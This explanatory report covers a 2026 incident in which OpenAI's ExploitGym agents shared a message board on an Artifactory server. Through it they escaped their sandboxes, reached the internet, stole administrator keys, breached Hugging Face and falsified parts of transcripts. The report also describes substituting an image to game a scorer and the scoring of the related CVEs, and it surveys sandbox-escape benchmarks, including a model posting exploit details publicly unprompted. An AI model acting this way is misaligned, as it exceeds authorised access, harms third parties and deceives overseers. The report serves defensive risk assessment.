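OpenAI says an agent first wrote a file to the company's Artifactory server on 20 April 2026. The problems began with tasks that agents could not do. On 8 May, during training, an agent without internet access received a spreadsheet task that depended on online documents. It tried and failed to reach them through Artifactory. On 12 May, another agent that was missing a protein database file left a note on the server asking others to upload it. Agents began finding such notes the next day, and the notes grew into a message board. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory. Around that time, an OpenAI team noticed the board and some of the disallowed internet access.

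On 26 June, agents running ExploitGym used their shared account and a previously unknown flaw to obtain administrator credentials for Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. The staff on call traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that nobody needed to stop it. Heavy agent traffic brought the server down late on 4 July, and responders found that someone had taken it over at administrator level. OpenAI had a rebuilt server online by 6 July and reported the flaw to JFrog the same day. Its incident response leaders did not yet realise how much the agents were communicating. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

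At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again, this time through a different unknown flaw in the rebuilt server. They also set up a new message board that day. On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. One of them tried to reach the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls stopped it, so it went through Artifactory instead.

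The agents reasoned that Hugging Face might host material about their evaluation tasks. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of its production workers, gained root access to at least one production machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code on a single worker to having administrative access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours. On 13 July, they used another unknown flaw to run code on OpenAI's own Artifactory server and took the key that signs its administrator tokens.

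Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity around Artifactory. Agents exploited the kernel flaw CVE-2026-53362 about four hours later, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, which connected the two investigations. OpenAI publicly disclosed its part on 21 July.

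### What outside investigators found

Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never joined the board.

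The investigators also describe a different motive from OpenAI, which says the agents were looking for solutions online. According to Wijk and colleagues, within hours of setting up the board the agents had worked out how to produce the answers, but they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would check how they had obtained them. The attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. The agents also worked on replacing the program they were supposed to attack with one that was easier to exploit, which fits what OpenAI says about the purpose of the CVE-2026-66384 exploit.

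The investigators had unusually good access for outsiders, but it was limited. OpenAI set the period in scope as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts the investigators read date from 7 July or later. They had the contents of the main board and about 1,300 transcripts, which left out a small fraction of the activity. The transcripts were so long that the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Agents had also falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated.

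OpenAI could redact non-public information and allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the models' reasoning. The investigators say that, except where they noted otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

The later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure was out of scope, and the investigators did not try to confirm OpenAI's report. Anyone scoring CVE-2026-66384 against the incident therefore relies mainly on OpenAI's description.

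### Matching the exploits to CVE records

JFrog published many candidate flaws in Artifactory: 13 on 27 July, 25 on 12 August and five more by the end of August. *Artifactory JFrog Artifactory*, stack.watch's running list of the product's flaws, shows 44 for 2026 and none for 2025.

OpenAI links two flaws to exploits by CVE number: CVE-2026-66384 in Artifactory and the kernel flaw. The table of dated events at the end of its report contains no CVE numbers. The entry for the kernel exploit on 19 July is easy to recognise from its description, but no entry clearly matches the exploit of CVE-2026-66384. The closest is an upload to an outside account on the evening of 9 July, the day OpenAI says that exploit began.

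Lutra Security's *Authenticated users may write data outside the intended Docker cache path* (2026) reproduces JFrog's record for CVE-2026-66384. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-65618* (2026) and *CVE-2026-65925* (2026) cover two flaws that let a caller make the server send requests it shouldn't. The CVE Program's *Potential authentication bypass leading to privilege escalation in Artifactory* (2026), the official record for CVE-2026-66014, describes a way to gain higher privileges. The last two flaws in this table resemble events in OpenAI's account, and their scores come from stack.watch.

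| CVE record | What an attacker gains | Base score | Published | Tied to an exploit by OpenAI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-66384 | Can write outside the intended cache location | 5.3 (Medium) | 12 August | Yes |
| CVE-2026-65618 | Can send unauthorised requests from the server | 6.5 (Medium) | 27 July | Not by number |
| CVE-2026-65925 | Can send unintended requests and read the replies | 6.5 (Medium) | 27 July | Not by number |
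| CVE-2026-66014 | Higher privileges | 8.8 (High) | 27 July | Not by number |
| CVE-2026-65616 | An administrator token | 8.8 (High) | 27 July | Not by number |
| CVE-2026-65617 | Can affect confidentiality, integrity and availability | 8.8 (High) | 27 July | Not by number |

The last column is blank because the matches are uncertain. CVE-2026-65616 lets an ordinary user become an administrator, as agents did on 26 June, and CVE-2026-65617 looks like the flaw they used to run code on the server on 13 July. These matches may well be right, but several other records from the same day also describe an ordinary user gaining higher privileges.

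Even more flaws could explain the internet access on 8 July. JFrog published six in July and August that involve making the server send requests for an attacker, with scores from 3.5 to 8.5. How severe the escape looked would depend largely on which one was picked.

Knowing which version of Artifactory OpenAI ran could rule out some candidates. CVE-2026-65618, for example, affects only versions before 7.133.6, so it played no part if OpenAI was running that version or a later one. But it-daily's *Before the Hugging Face Breach* reported that JFrog had not disclosed OpenAI's version, and that neither company had confirmed whether the July records covered the exploited flaws. OpenAI's later report identified only one exploited flaw by CVE number, CVE-2026-66384, which JFrog published in August.

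Even the number of flaws is unclear. Security Affairs' *OpenAI AI Model Used JFrog Artifactory Zero-Day Before Hugging Face Breach* says JFrog credited OpenAI's models with finding nine. ToolsLib (2026), relaying a BleepingComputer report, lists eight CVE records associated with one Artifactory release. Neither number shows how many flaws the agents exploited during the incident, since they may have found some without using them.

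The severity of the whole attack is a little easier to estimate. None of the flaws in the table is rated Critical, but according to ToolsLib, JFrog warns in its release notes that attackers could chain several of them into a critical attack if the server allows anonymous access, which is off by default. That is consistent with FIRST's chaining method, which gives a score of 9.8 for an easy takeover of the server without an account.

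### Rescoring CVE-2026-66384

JFrog's vector for CVE-2026-66384 is AV:N/AC:H/PR:L/UI:N for exploitability and S:U/C:N/I:H/A:N for scope and impact. An attacker with network access and a basic account can, under certain conditions, write data where it doesn't belong. The attack doesn't expose data or disrupt the server, so its only impact is on integrity, which JFrog rates high.

This describes the confirmed result of the exploit fairly well. Agents got Artifactory to store their own content under the name of a trusted container image, a packaged program that other machines download and run. They were trying to get OpenAI's evaluation system to start the substituted image as the target of their task, which would have let them run any command on it. OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that any workload downloaded or ran the image. OpenAI also says this activity did not contribute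 to the Hugging Face intrusion.

The published score works out as follows:

- Impact = 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595
- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 1.620
- Sum = 5.215, which rounds up to 5.3

Three environmental changes seem relevant to a package server that agents use.

| Change | Impact | Exploitability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (published vector) | 3.60 | 1.62 | 5.3 |
| Privileges required: None | 3.60 | 2.22 | 5.9 |
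| Scope: Changed | 3.99 | 1.78 | 6.3 |
| Integrity requirement: High | 5.39 | 1.62 | 7.1 |
| All three | 5.93 | 2.22 | 8.9 |

With scope Changed, the 1.08 multiplier also applies. A High integrity requirement has the largest effect of the three because it multiplies the integrity value by 1.5, raising it from 0.56 to 0.84.

**Privileges required.** An analyst working from OpenAI's report should leave this value at Low, because the report doesn't say what access the agents held when they exploited the flaw. Choosing None because the operator issued the agents an account is debatable, as it was for the kernel flaw, and that reason may not even apply here, because OpenAI had removed the shared account from new workloads a few days before the exploit. A better reason would be that the server accepted callers with no account. OpenAI mentions anonymous access tokens that the server issued on 9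 July, and parts of the cache that anyone could read without logging in. If anonymous callers could also make the requests that this exploit needed, None is correct for that deployment, and the score is 5.9.

Scope could be rated Changed because a package server exists to supply other machines, so corrupting a trusted image harms any machine that runs it. But the confirmed damage was all inside Artifactory's own cache, which supports JFrog's choice of Unchanged. An operator whose systems start cached images automatically could still call the wider harm a reasonable worst case. It would then have to rate the harm to the machine that runs the image, where the attacker could read, alter and stop everything. With all three impacts rated High, the score is 8.5. The 6.3 in the table applies only if the other machine loses integrity and nothing else. Such a case would be hard to find here, since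 an agent that controls what a container runs can usually read the container's data too.

Setting the **integrity requirement** to High, which gives a score of 7.1, seems reasonable. It is the easiest change to defend, and the case for it doesn't depend on who the attacker is. Many research workloads installed software from this server, so they needed its contents to be genuine. The targeted image also belonged to a test that OpenAI uses to decide what safeguards a model needs, and FIRST recommends a higher integrity requirement for data that people use directly in risk decisions. An agent that successfully replaced the image could have passed the test without showing the skill it measures.

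The combined score of 8.9, just below Critical, depends on all three arguments, and the evidence clearly supports only one.

JFrog's value for attack complexity is also questionable. It chose High for CVE-2026-66384, whose description includes the phrase "specific remote-repository conditions". But it chose Low for CVE-2026-66014, which is also described as exploitable "under specific conditions". If the conditions for CVE-2026-66384 depend only on how an administrator configured the server, FIRST's rule is to assume that configuration and score the complexity as Low, which would make the base score 6.5. JFrog may know of another obstacle that the short description leaves out.

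### EPSS, CISA's triage and the KEV listing

These scores would not have helped OpenAI on 9 July, because the flaw got its CVE record 34 days later, on 12 August. They matter to other Artifactory operators, who must decide how quickly to install the fix. Those operators also had three other signals, which conflicted.

The EPSS scores gave little reason for urgency. CraftedSignal's *CVE-2026-66384* (2026) lists a probability of 0.26% from before the flaw was added to KEV. SIRP's *CVE-2026-66384 on CISA KEV* gives 0.58% as of late August. Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-66384* gives about 0.6%, which places the flaw at the 46.4th percentile. CVE-2026-66014, which nobody has publicly confirmed as exploited, has a slightly higher score of 0.64%, at the 52nd percentile, according to stack.watch's *Artifactory Auth Handling Weakness Enabling Privilege Escalation* (2026).

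The low EPSS score for CVE-2026-66384 may be reasonable. EPSS forecasts the activity of attackers in general, and one company's agents exploiting one private server is weak evidence about whether criminals will attack other servers next month. For an operator that runs similar agents next to a similar server, the OpenAI incident is probably more relevant than the EPSS score.

CISA's triage entries also favored waiting. The CVE Program record shows that about 45 minutes after JFrog published CVE-2026-66014, CISA added SSVC values of "none" for exploitation, "no" for automatable and "total" for technical impact. If this was one of the flaws that agents had used earlier that month, "none" was wrong when CISA entered it. CISA could not have known this from public information, because neither company had matched the records to the exploits.

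On 27 August, CISA added CVE-2026-66384 to the KEV catalogue, along with the kernel flaw and an older flaw in the file-sharing program ownCloud. Yet in early September, SOCRadar's *CVE-2026-66384* still showed CISA's SSVC value for exploitation as "none" next to the KEV listing. An operator that sorted its patches by the SSVC field would have treated the flaw as unexploited, even though CISA's own catalogue listed it as exploited.

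The two can agree, as they do for CVE-2026-82329, an Artifactory flaw that JFrog published on 28 August with a score of 9.8. CISA added it to KEV on 2 September. CVE Program's *CVE-2026-82329* shows SSVC values, dated the same day, of "active" for exploitation, "yes" for automatable and "total" for technical impact.

### Exploitation inside the developer's own network

People usually say a flaw has been exploited "in the wild" when attackers have used it against real victims, not when researchers have shown in a laboratory that it works. CVE-2026-66384 doesn't fit either description well. The only exploitation that OpenAI reports was by its own models, on its own server, during a test it was running.

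CISA said it had added the three flaws "based on evidence of active exploitation", but didn't name the evidence in the alert reproduced in Viry.cz's *CVE-2026-66384*. Knox Systems' *CVE-2026-66384* (2026) cites OpenAI's technical report as a reference for the flaw, so the incident was probably at least part of the basis for the listing.

One can object that this stretches the idea of exploitation in the wild. Companies routinely attack their own systems to find weaknesses, and nobody adds the results to KEV. Here, the same company ran the agents and owned the server, and it could stop the attack by ending the test. The alert also describes flaws of this kind as a frequent route for "malicious cyber actors", but there is no public evidence that any such actor had used this one.

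The listing still seems right, because a company's tests are usually excluded on the grounds that the company authorised them. OpenAI had authorised its agents to attack the targets in ExploitGym, but not the package server. The server was a working system that other research depended on, and the substitution succeeded. If an employee had done the same thing without permission, few people would call it a laboratory demonstration. Other attackers may follow, since SOCRadar reports one public repository with exploit code for the flaw.

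KEV can't show how this evidence differs from the evidence for CVE-2026-82329. In September, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) cited public reports that attackers were exploiting that flaw in the wild. An operator with an internet-facing Artifactory server and no agents has good reason to worry more about CVE-2026-82329. For an operator whose internal server handles many requests from agents, the risks are closer than the scores of 9.8 and 5.3 imply.

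KEV also depends on someone matching an exploit to a CVE number. OpenAI describes agents exploiting other Artifactory flaws on 26 June, 8 July and 13 July, with much more serious results. But stack.watch lists only CVE-2026-66384 and CVE-2026-82329 as known exploited Artifactory flaws. The flaws that gave agents administrator access and a route to Hugging Face may be missing from KEV simply because OpenAI described them without CVE numbers.

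### CISA's deadlines under BOD 26-04

KEV matters most to US federal agencies, which have to act on it. On 10 June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face intrusion, CISA issued a new directive on how quickly they must fix flaws. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) bases the deadline on four questions:

1. Is the vulnerable system publicly exposed?
2. Is the flaw in KEV?
3. Can an attacker automate every step needed to exploit it?
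4. Does exploitation give the attacker partial or total control of the system?

CISA publishes the answers to the last three questions for each CVE, and the agency answers the first from its own records. The questions don't include the CVSS score, so a flaw rated 5.3 can get a shorter deadline than one rated 8.8.

The four questions have 16 possible combinations of answers. Bright Defense's *CISA BOD 26-04 Accelerates Federal Patching* lists time limits of 3, 14 and 60 days, or the next major upgrade. Inside Privacy explains that this last option lets an agency wait until the system's next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild. According to Tenable, if a flaw is in KEV and gives an attacker total control, the agency must fix it within three days, whether or not the system is exposed, and check the system for signs of a break-in.

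The directive doesn't bind OpenAI, but CISA encourages other organisations to adopt similar policies, so it is reasonable to ask how it would have applied to a server like OpenAI's.

Between 12 and 27 August, CVE-2026-66384 was not in KEV, CISA considered it not automatable, and its technical impact was partial. If outsiders also couldn't reach the server, all four questions had their least urgent answers. The operator could presumably have waited for the next major upgrade, although agents had exploited the flaw in July. The KEV listing on 27 August changed one answer, and CISA set a deadline of 10 September, 14 days later. Under CISA's instructions, each agency still has to assess its own systems' exposure, which also affects the deadline.

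CISA rated the technical impact of CVE-2026-66014 as total. If OpenAI or JFrog had confirmed that agents exploited it and CISA had added it to KEV, agencies would face a three-day deadline under Tenable's reading of the table. Without a KEV listing, they don't face that deadline.

SSVC's question about automation is hard to answer when the attacker is an agent. CISA answered "no" for CVE-2026-66384, which is defensible because the question is about attacks across many targets, and OpenAI's agents used this flaw against one server whose surroundings they had studied for some time. Taken literally, though, the answer might be yes, since software carried out the whole exploit and no person directed it. A capable agent can also work through steps that would defeat a simple script, so CISA may have to decide whether an attack counts as automated when it needs an agent's judgement at each target.

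### A server that only agents could reach

The exposure question is useful when the attacker is on the internet. According to Inside Privacy's summary, the directive requires agencies to continuously identify and tag systems that can be reached from outside their network at a routable internet address. OpenAI's internal Artifactory server would most likely not have counted as exposed, although OpenAI's agents could reach it easily.

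This is a sensible way to set priorities in most organisations. No agency can fix everything in three days, and a flaw on an internet-facing server is exposed to far more people than an internal one, which mainly staff can reach. But where AI agents are the likely attackers, the question has the same weakness as lowering the attack vector to Adjacent, which would reduce the score of CVE-2026-66384 from 5.3 to 4.8.

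The FIRST guidance is stricter on this point than CISA's question, which covers only incoming connections. FIRST allows the reduction for systems on an isolated network with no access to *or from* the internet. A package server that fetches software from public sources has access to the internet even if nobody outside can connect to it, so on a careful reading it doesn't qualify. At OpenAI, the outgoing connection mattered because agents used it to reach the internet.

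OpenAI's new rules no longer allow high-risk workloads to have "direct or transitive" internet access, so an agent must not be able to get online through another system it can reach. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) goes further and advises operators to assume that agents will find and use any resource they can access. By either standard, the package server would have been recognizable as a risk before anyone knew of a flaw in it.

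Exposure can also change during an attack. On 19 July, agents used stolen credentials to create public entry points in OpenAI's cloud environment, which may have opened part of the internal infrastructure to internet traffic. Under BOD 26-04, a system's deadline changes when the facts about it change, so an affected server could have gone from unexposed to exposed that afternoon. The operator would have had to notice the change first, since the agents had not told anyone about it.

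An agency that runs AI agents could list the internal systems they can reach and patch those on the schedule it uses for exposed systems. It wouldn't have to wait for CISA to revise the question, because the directive tells agencies to fix flaws as quickly as possible and sets only a deadline. The agency would still have to answer "no" to CISA's question for most of those systems.

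## Testing whether a model can escape its sandbox

A CVSS score doesn't depend on which model is in the sandbox, but an operator that can't patch every flaw at once also needs to know whether the model it runs could exploit a given flaw. Several tests help answer this. In most of them, the tester measures capability by telling the model to break out, or break in, and counting how often it succeeds.

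### How SandboxEscapeBench works

The most direct test is SandboxEscapeBench, a public benchmark from researchers at the University of Oxford and AISI. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who can already run code inside a container. The researchers note that operators give agents this access by design, so getting in is "not a barrier". Such an attacker starts with a shell and an account, a position that CVSS describes badly.

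The agent gets a command line and the usual utilities. It can reach the host and the internet over the network, but has no search tool. In most scenarios it has root access inside the container, so anyone scoring an escape would have to check whether it requires root or would also work from an ordinary account. The prompt tells the agent that it is in a container and must get out, but not which weakness to look for. Nobody monitors the agent, and it can keep trying until it uses up its budget of tokens, the small units of text used to measure a model's work. Marchand and colleagues leave out hardware attacks, escapes from virtual machines and attempts to talk a human into helping.

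An agent that passes this kind of test ends up outside its sandbox, which is hazardous. The benchmark therefore runs the sandbox, a container, inside a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own kernel. A file in the virtual machine holds a secret string that the agent can read only by leaving the container. If the agent submits the exact string, it has escaped the container, but it is still inside the virtual machine, which has no known flaws.

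During development, models found four unintended escape routes, two of which relied on default credentials left in the virtual machine. The researchers closed these routes in the outer layer, then read transcripts of successful runs to check that the agent had used the intended weakness.

There are 18 public scenarios in three layers:

- Four concern orchestration, the software that manages containers across many machines. They include exposed secrets and weak network policies.
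- Eight concern the runtime, which starts and confines each container. Some are configuration mistakes, such as excessive privileges, and others are flaws in the runtime itself.
- Six concern the host's kernel, including flaws that let an ordinary user gain higher privileges.

CVE-2026-53362 would belong in the kernel group. Many of the runtime and orchestration scenarios would never get a CVE record, because the cause is a setting someone chose. The benchmark counts both kinds as escapes. This makes sense for an operator, but it means the overall success rate doesn't measure how often a model exploits scorable flaws.

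One expert rated each scenario's difficulty from 1 to 5, based on how long a security professional with experience of container escapes would need to complete it. Scenarios at levels 1 and 2 should take such a person less than half an hour. Two other experts rated the scenarios independently and largely agreed.

Marchand and colleagues also keep a private test set. All the public scenarios use documented weaknesses with known exploits, which may already be in a model's training data or may end up there after the benchmark has been public for a while. The private scenarios presumably guard against this. The results below are for the public scenarios.

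### What the first models could do

The first round covered nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Each had five attempts at each scenario, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The paper gives overall results for five of the models as follows.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 40–60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 39–59% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27% | 19–37% |
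| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 11–27% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16% | 9–24% |

Success rates fell steeply as difficulty rose, which the averages don't show. The larger models did well at levels 1 and 2, which mostly involve configuration mistakes. At level 3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts. No model succeeded at level 4 or 5.

Many attempts cost about a dollar. Each tenfold increase in the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Marchand and colleagues warn that this trend describes the whole set of scenarios and may not hold for a single flaw. A model might fail to exploit a flaw at every budget tested and then succeed at a slightly larger one.

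The small number of attempts is another reason to be cautious about results for individual flaws. Zero successes in five attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to 43%, by the method the paper uses for its confidence intervals. An operator running hundreds of copies of an agent couldn't rely on such a result.

Some of the failures also reflect unwillingness. The researchers used a short prompt and did not try to get around refusals. GPT-5.2 refused four of the 18 scenarios at the outset, and in 92% of its failed attempts it stopped before its tokens ran out. Opus 4.5 never stopped early. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may explain why GPT-5.2 did worse than the older GPT-5, but say they can't tell without knowing how OpenAI trained it. Stopping early could be part of the explanation. If so, 27% understates what GPT-5.2 could do if someone persuaded it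 to continue, or if it had its own reason to.

In a separate experiment, the researchers told GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 which weakness was present. With budgets under about 100,000 tokens, the hint helped both models a lot, so finding the weakness was a large part of the work. With more tokens, the hint still roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success rate on hard scenarios, but GPT-5 did about as well without it. Giving the hint is closer to CVSS's assumption that the attacker has already found the flaw.

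### Newer models and crashed sandboxes

The results were out of date within about two months of publication. The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, solved every scenario at least once in five attempts, including those at levels 4 and 5.

That isn't a like-for-like comparison with the first round. The newer models had 40 times as many tokens, and solving a scenario once in five attempts is easier than solving it every time. The paper's count of failed attempts allows a fairer one. If each model made the full 90 attempts, the success rates would be:

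| Model | Failed attempts | Failures in which the sandbox crashed | Implied success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 14 | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 30 | 19 | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31 | 20 | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 32 | 15 | 64% |

All of Mythos Preview's failures involved a crash. The agent tried something destructive, the container or virtual machine stopped responding, and the agent could do nothing more. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because in a real deployment it would attract attention and end the attack.

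Under CVSS, a service that stops responding has lost availability, and when the virtual machine goes down, the harm extends beyond the container. An agent that fails to escape could therefore take down a host and every other container running on it. The benchmark's success rate measures only loss of confidentiality, because the agent succeeds by reading a file on the host, so it leaves out some attempts that did real damage.

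SandboxEscapeBench's public scenarios can no longer separate the strongest models, but the benchmark is still useful for testing a cheaper or older model, or a particular container configuration. The paper advises developers to treat ordinary containers as insufficient by default. It also cites guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that a virtual machine should be the minimum, with a container inside it to remove unneeded privileges. Even that setup may not contain a model, since two of OpenAI's agents took control of the virtual machine around their sandbox in July 2026, and SandboxEscapeBench doesn't test it.

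### Mythos Preview's escape on request

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report it published with the model in April 2026, describes an escape in a less structured test. A simulated user told an early version of the model to escape a secured sandbox and message the researcher in charge. The sandbox was supposed to allow access to only a few approved services. The model gained broad internet access and sent the message. It then posted details of its exploit on several obscure but public websites without being asked.

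The escape is evidence only of capability, because the model was following an instruction. The posts are a small piece of evidence about propensity, because the model used its access for something outside the request. Anthropic also noted that the model had not shown it could reach its own weights, so this was a sandbox escape without self-exfiltration.

One reported success shows that a route out of the sandbox existed, but it doesn't give a success rate. A score for whatever flaw the model used would cover the access it gained, but not the posts it chose to make with that access.

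### Zero Energy

Every weakness in SandboxEscapeBench was documented in advance. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a later test of whether models could find and exploit an attack path for themselves in a company network that had no planted weaknesses and whose security design experts had reviewed. The agents had to take over a network rather than leave a container, so the result mostly concerns what an agent could do after an escape.

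The simulated network, Zero Energy, belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists protections that include separate domains for corporate, management and research systems, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and automated protection on individual machines. The agents began on a computer with access to the network but no credentials for any of the domains. Their only guidance was the goal of gaining administrative control of the Windows systems in the research domain.

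Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the test network.

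No model had completed AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network until April, when Mythos Preview did, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). On Zero Energy, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

A mistake in the router's configuration in AISI's test let the models reach protected internal services from their starting computer without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. The result therefore overstates the threat from outside criminals, who would normally have to complete that stage.

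The mistake matters less to an operator worried about its own agents, because those agents often already have a route to internal services. The accidental starting position was closer to theirs than the one AISI had intended, though it may still have allowed more access than a careful operator would.

Other conditions favoured the attacker. Zorz notes that the network had no security team and no human or AI responders, and that AISI had turned off a built-in Windows protection because it worked badly in the simulation. The systems lacked patches from September 2026 onwards, so the models, tested in November, may have been able to use some recently published flaws as well as the new techniques they devised. The network was small, ran entirely on the company's premises and had no real users.

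The absence of responders may be the most important of these conditions. A 15-hour run would give a security team a long time to notice the attack, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model was barely better at evasion than GPT-5.6 Sol, scoring 52% against 51%. Irregular also reported that GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets, which seems to conflict with AISI's result for the same model. The two may define "hardened" differently. Zero Energy had strong protections, but it also had the router mistake and a disabled defence, so Irregular might not have called it fully hardened.

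The disagreement matters because OpenAI uses the word in its risk rating. OpenAI rates a model Critical for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. AISI said its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the Critical threshold. Zero Energy is better evidence for the second criterion than for the first, since one simulated network can't show what a model would do against many real systems.

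### Using test results in a score

These results don't belong in a base score, but they can inform some of the judgements behind one, especially when the model succeeds. If a model exploits a flaw in all five attempts, that supports setting attack complexity to Low, because the attacker can expect repeatable success. Five failures don't justify setting it to High, since a more skilled attacker might find the exploit easy.

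Cost and time have no effect either, so a flaw that takes GPT-6 Astra 42 hours to exploit gets the same value as one that takes GPT-6.2 Astra 15 hours.

The case is stronger for exploit maturity, the threat metric in version 4.0. An analyst may set it to Attacked if a tool that simplifies the attack exists, even if the tool is private. A model that exploits a particular flaw for a dollar, with no help beyond a short prompt, is arguably such a tool. But the same argument would apply to almost every flaw with a public exploit, leaving few to rate as Proof-of-Concept. FIRST presumably meant tools built for a specific flaw.

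In practice the argument changes few scores, because Attacked is already the default and a test result could only stop an operator from lowering the score. An operator that has seen its own model exploit a flaw would have a good reason not to lower that flaw's score. SandboxEscapeBench adds little here, because all the weaknesses it tests have known exploits. Tests on flaws that have a CVE record but no public exploit would be more useful for this metric.

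A "yes" to SSVC's question about automation requires evidence about the steps before the escape as well as the escape itself. SandboxEscapeBench can show that an agent can automate the escape, but it starts after the attacker has got in and ends at the first file outside the container.

The Zero Energy result is hard to score because it applies to a whole network. The agents combined what they had learned across several systems, so their success rate of 12 out of 12 can't be divided among the flaws they used. An analyst could score the attack as a chain if each flaw were known and listed, but would have to leave out the router mistake because it was a configuration error.

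AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards and says the results don't describe public use. This is the right design for measuring capability, since a safeguard could hide it, but it limits what an operator can conclude about its own deployment. To argue that modified attack complexity is High because a reviewer checks its agent's actions, an operator would need a test of the agent with the reviewer running.

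### What models do without being told

In all of these tests, the model was instructed to attack. An operator who gives an agent ordinary work needs to know how often it would attack something without being asked, and there is far less evidence on that.

Some of the evidence comes from accidents. Marchand and colleagues describe a 2024 case in which OpenAI's o1, during a hacking exercise, found a misconfigured service on the machine hosting the test and used it to read protected files. The July 2026 incident is the largest example. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that the agents were running with reduced safeguards and that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. In both cases, though, the model was already working on a hacking task, so attacking something nearby was a smaller step than it would be for an agent updating a spreadsheet, for example.

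Accidents happen under uncontrolled conditions, so they can't be used to estimate a rate for ordinary use. In a preliminary comparison after the July incident, OpenAI found that attacks on infrastructure fell more than 100-fold with its production setup. This is the most relevant figure so far for companies that use OpenAI's products, which come with that setup rather than the one used in the July tests.

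It is unclear how much of the fall reflects the model's own tendencies, because a production setup would change both the safeguards and how long the agents could reason. If OpenAI counted only the attacks that got past its safeguards, the figure reflects those safeguards as much as the model's propensity to attack. The difference may not matter to an operator that keeps the safeguards on, but it would matter a great deal to one that planned to change the setup.

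A 100-fold fall is also a ratio, so the remaining risk depends on the starting rate. Suppose, for illustration, that one run in 50 attacked infrastructure under the test conditions. One pass through ExploitGym is 898 runs, so an operator would expect about 18 attacks. After a 100-fold fall, the rate would be one in 5,000, and the chance of at least one attack would be 16% in 898 runs and 86% in 10,000. This assumes that the runs are independent, which they weren't in July, when agents shared what they had found. The lower rate could reasonably reassure a company with a handful of agents, but one with tens of thousands should still expect attacks.

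Such a rate would be hard to add to a vulnerability's score because it depends on the model, the task and the safeguards. The same flaw could have a different rate in each deployment. An operator can use the rate outside the score, for example to decide which agents' machines to patch first.

### OpenAI's continual containment tests

A developer can also use a capable model to test one particular sandbox. OpenAI did this after another escape. On 20 September 2026, an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment through a gap in its network filtering, and the company's kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

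OpenAI then cut off its frontier models' internet access during training, Campbell (2026) reported on 23 October in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI's post from the same day, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, describes giving the company's strongest models large amounts of computing power to attack the new boundaries. The post groups what they found into three categories: escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and communication between tasks that were supposed to be isolated from each other. SandboxEscapeBench leaves out the first category.

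OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, says that the company's strongest models continually test the containment. A one-off test goes out of date when someone changes the environment or introduces a stronger model. The first round of SandboxEscapeBench lasted about two months. Continual testing deals with both kinds of change, provided the model doing the testing is at least as capable as the one being contained.

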